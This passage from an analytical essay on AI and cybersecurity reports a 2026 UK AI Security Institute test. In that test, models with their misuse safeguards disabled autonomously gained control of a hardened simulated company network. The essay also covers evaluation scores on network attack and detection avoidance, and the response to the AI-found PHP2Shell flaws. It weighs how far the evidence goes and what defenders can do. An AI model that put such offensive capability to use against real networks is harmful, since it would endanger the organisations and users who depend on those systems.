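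A year of documented attacks and tests has made that complaint less fair than it was in 2025. His doubts about catastrophe have held up better, and his interest in incentives fits Lyne and MacColl's account of ransomware gangs. But incentives depend partly on cost, which AI has changed.

### The hardest test network

The clearest figures on cost come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. The models started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the fictional company's research systems without human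 help.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. No model had completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company until April, when Claude Mythos Preview did.

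The conditions favoured the attacker in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so an ordinary customer would not get the same results. Automatic protection ran on the computers, but no security team watched the network or responded. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that some Windows protections were off, that the systems lacked patches from September onwards, and that a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. This could have made the attack easier or harder, since real companies have more security products but also more forgotten accounts and old machines.

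The result is therefore strong evidence about networks that rely on good configuration alone, but weak evidence about networks with alert staff. An outside test, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, points the same way. The model solved every short exercise in attacking networks and exploiting flaws, where GPT-5.6 Sol had averaged 94% and 85%. However, it scored 52% on exercises in avoiding detection, practically the same as the older model's 51%, and had no success against fully hardened targets.

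In a response quoted in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC similarly warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But it thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that fail to meet basic official standards. Organisations that monitor their networks could probably detect such attacks. The NCSC now wants organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours.

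AISI tested only the attacking side. A company could give the same model to its own security staff, and a dozen runs at the median price would cost about $2,000. Most firms could easily afford that, so RUSI's worry about the cost of the best models doesn't yet apply to a network of this size. Closing every attack route the model finds would cost much more, and AISI's figures exclude that work. A better test of whether AI favours attackers or defenders would let defenders use the model and make repairs first, then measure how often the attacker still succeeds.

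Defenders may have only a short time to do this. The NCSC expects open models, which attackers already use, to reach a comparable level during 2027.

### The PHP emergency

In October 2026, defenders had to respond to two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. The flaws could let an attacker run programs on a web server without logging in. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) counts them among the flaws that AI discovered. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) recounts how the PHP team released its fixes on 21 October and organisations worldwide hurried to install them.

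Details leaked before the patch was ready, so defenders lost the head start they should have had. Amazon found an attempted attack from 17 October, four days before the fix, according to a statement quoted in Tsai's *PHP2Shell* (2026). OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports an attempt on the security firm's decoy servers about 16 hours before the release. In terms of the invented example, the attack was ready before day 0, and no company could have patched quickly enough to avoid exposure. Some took their websites offline instead, which kept attackers out but also stopped the service.

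The feared wave of attacks did not follow immediately. OffSeq saw attempts from only nine internet addresses in its first 48 hours of observation, though it had few decoys and the number of addresses may not match the number of attackers. Mass attacks had still not been seen in late October, when SC Media UK published *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

Irei asks whether the industry overreacted. The small number of known attacks doesn't settle this, because it could mean either that the flaws were hard to exploit or that the rush to patch worked. Comparing sites that patched on the first day with similar sites that waited would help. Without that comparison, the emergency shows that defenders can move very fast when a flaw makes headlines. It doesn't show that they could do so every week, and customers who face hundreds of fixes in a single update can't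 treat each one as an emergency.

Neglected websites are in a worse position. OffSeq lists affected versions back to PHP 5.4, released in 2012, but lists fixes only for the four current branches and three older ones. A site on anything older has to move to a newer version first, which can mean rewriting parts of the site. Its owner may take months to do this or may never hear of the problem, and attackers who missed the first week can still attack the site later.
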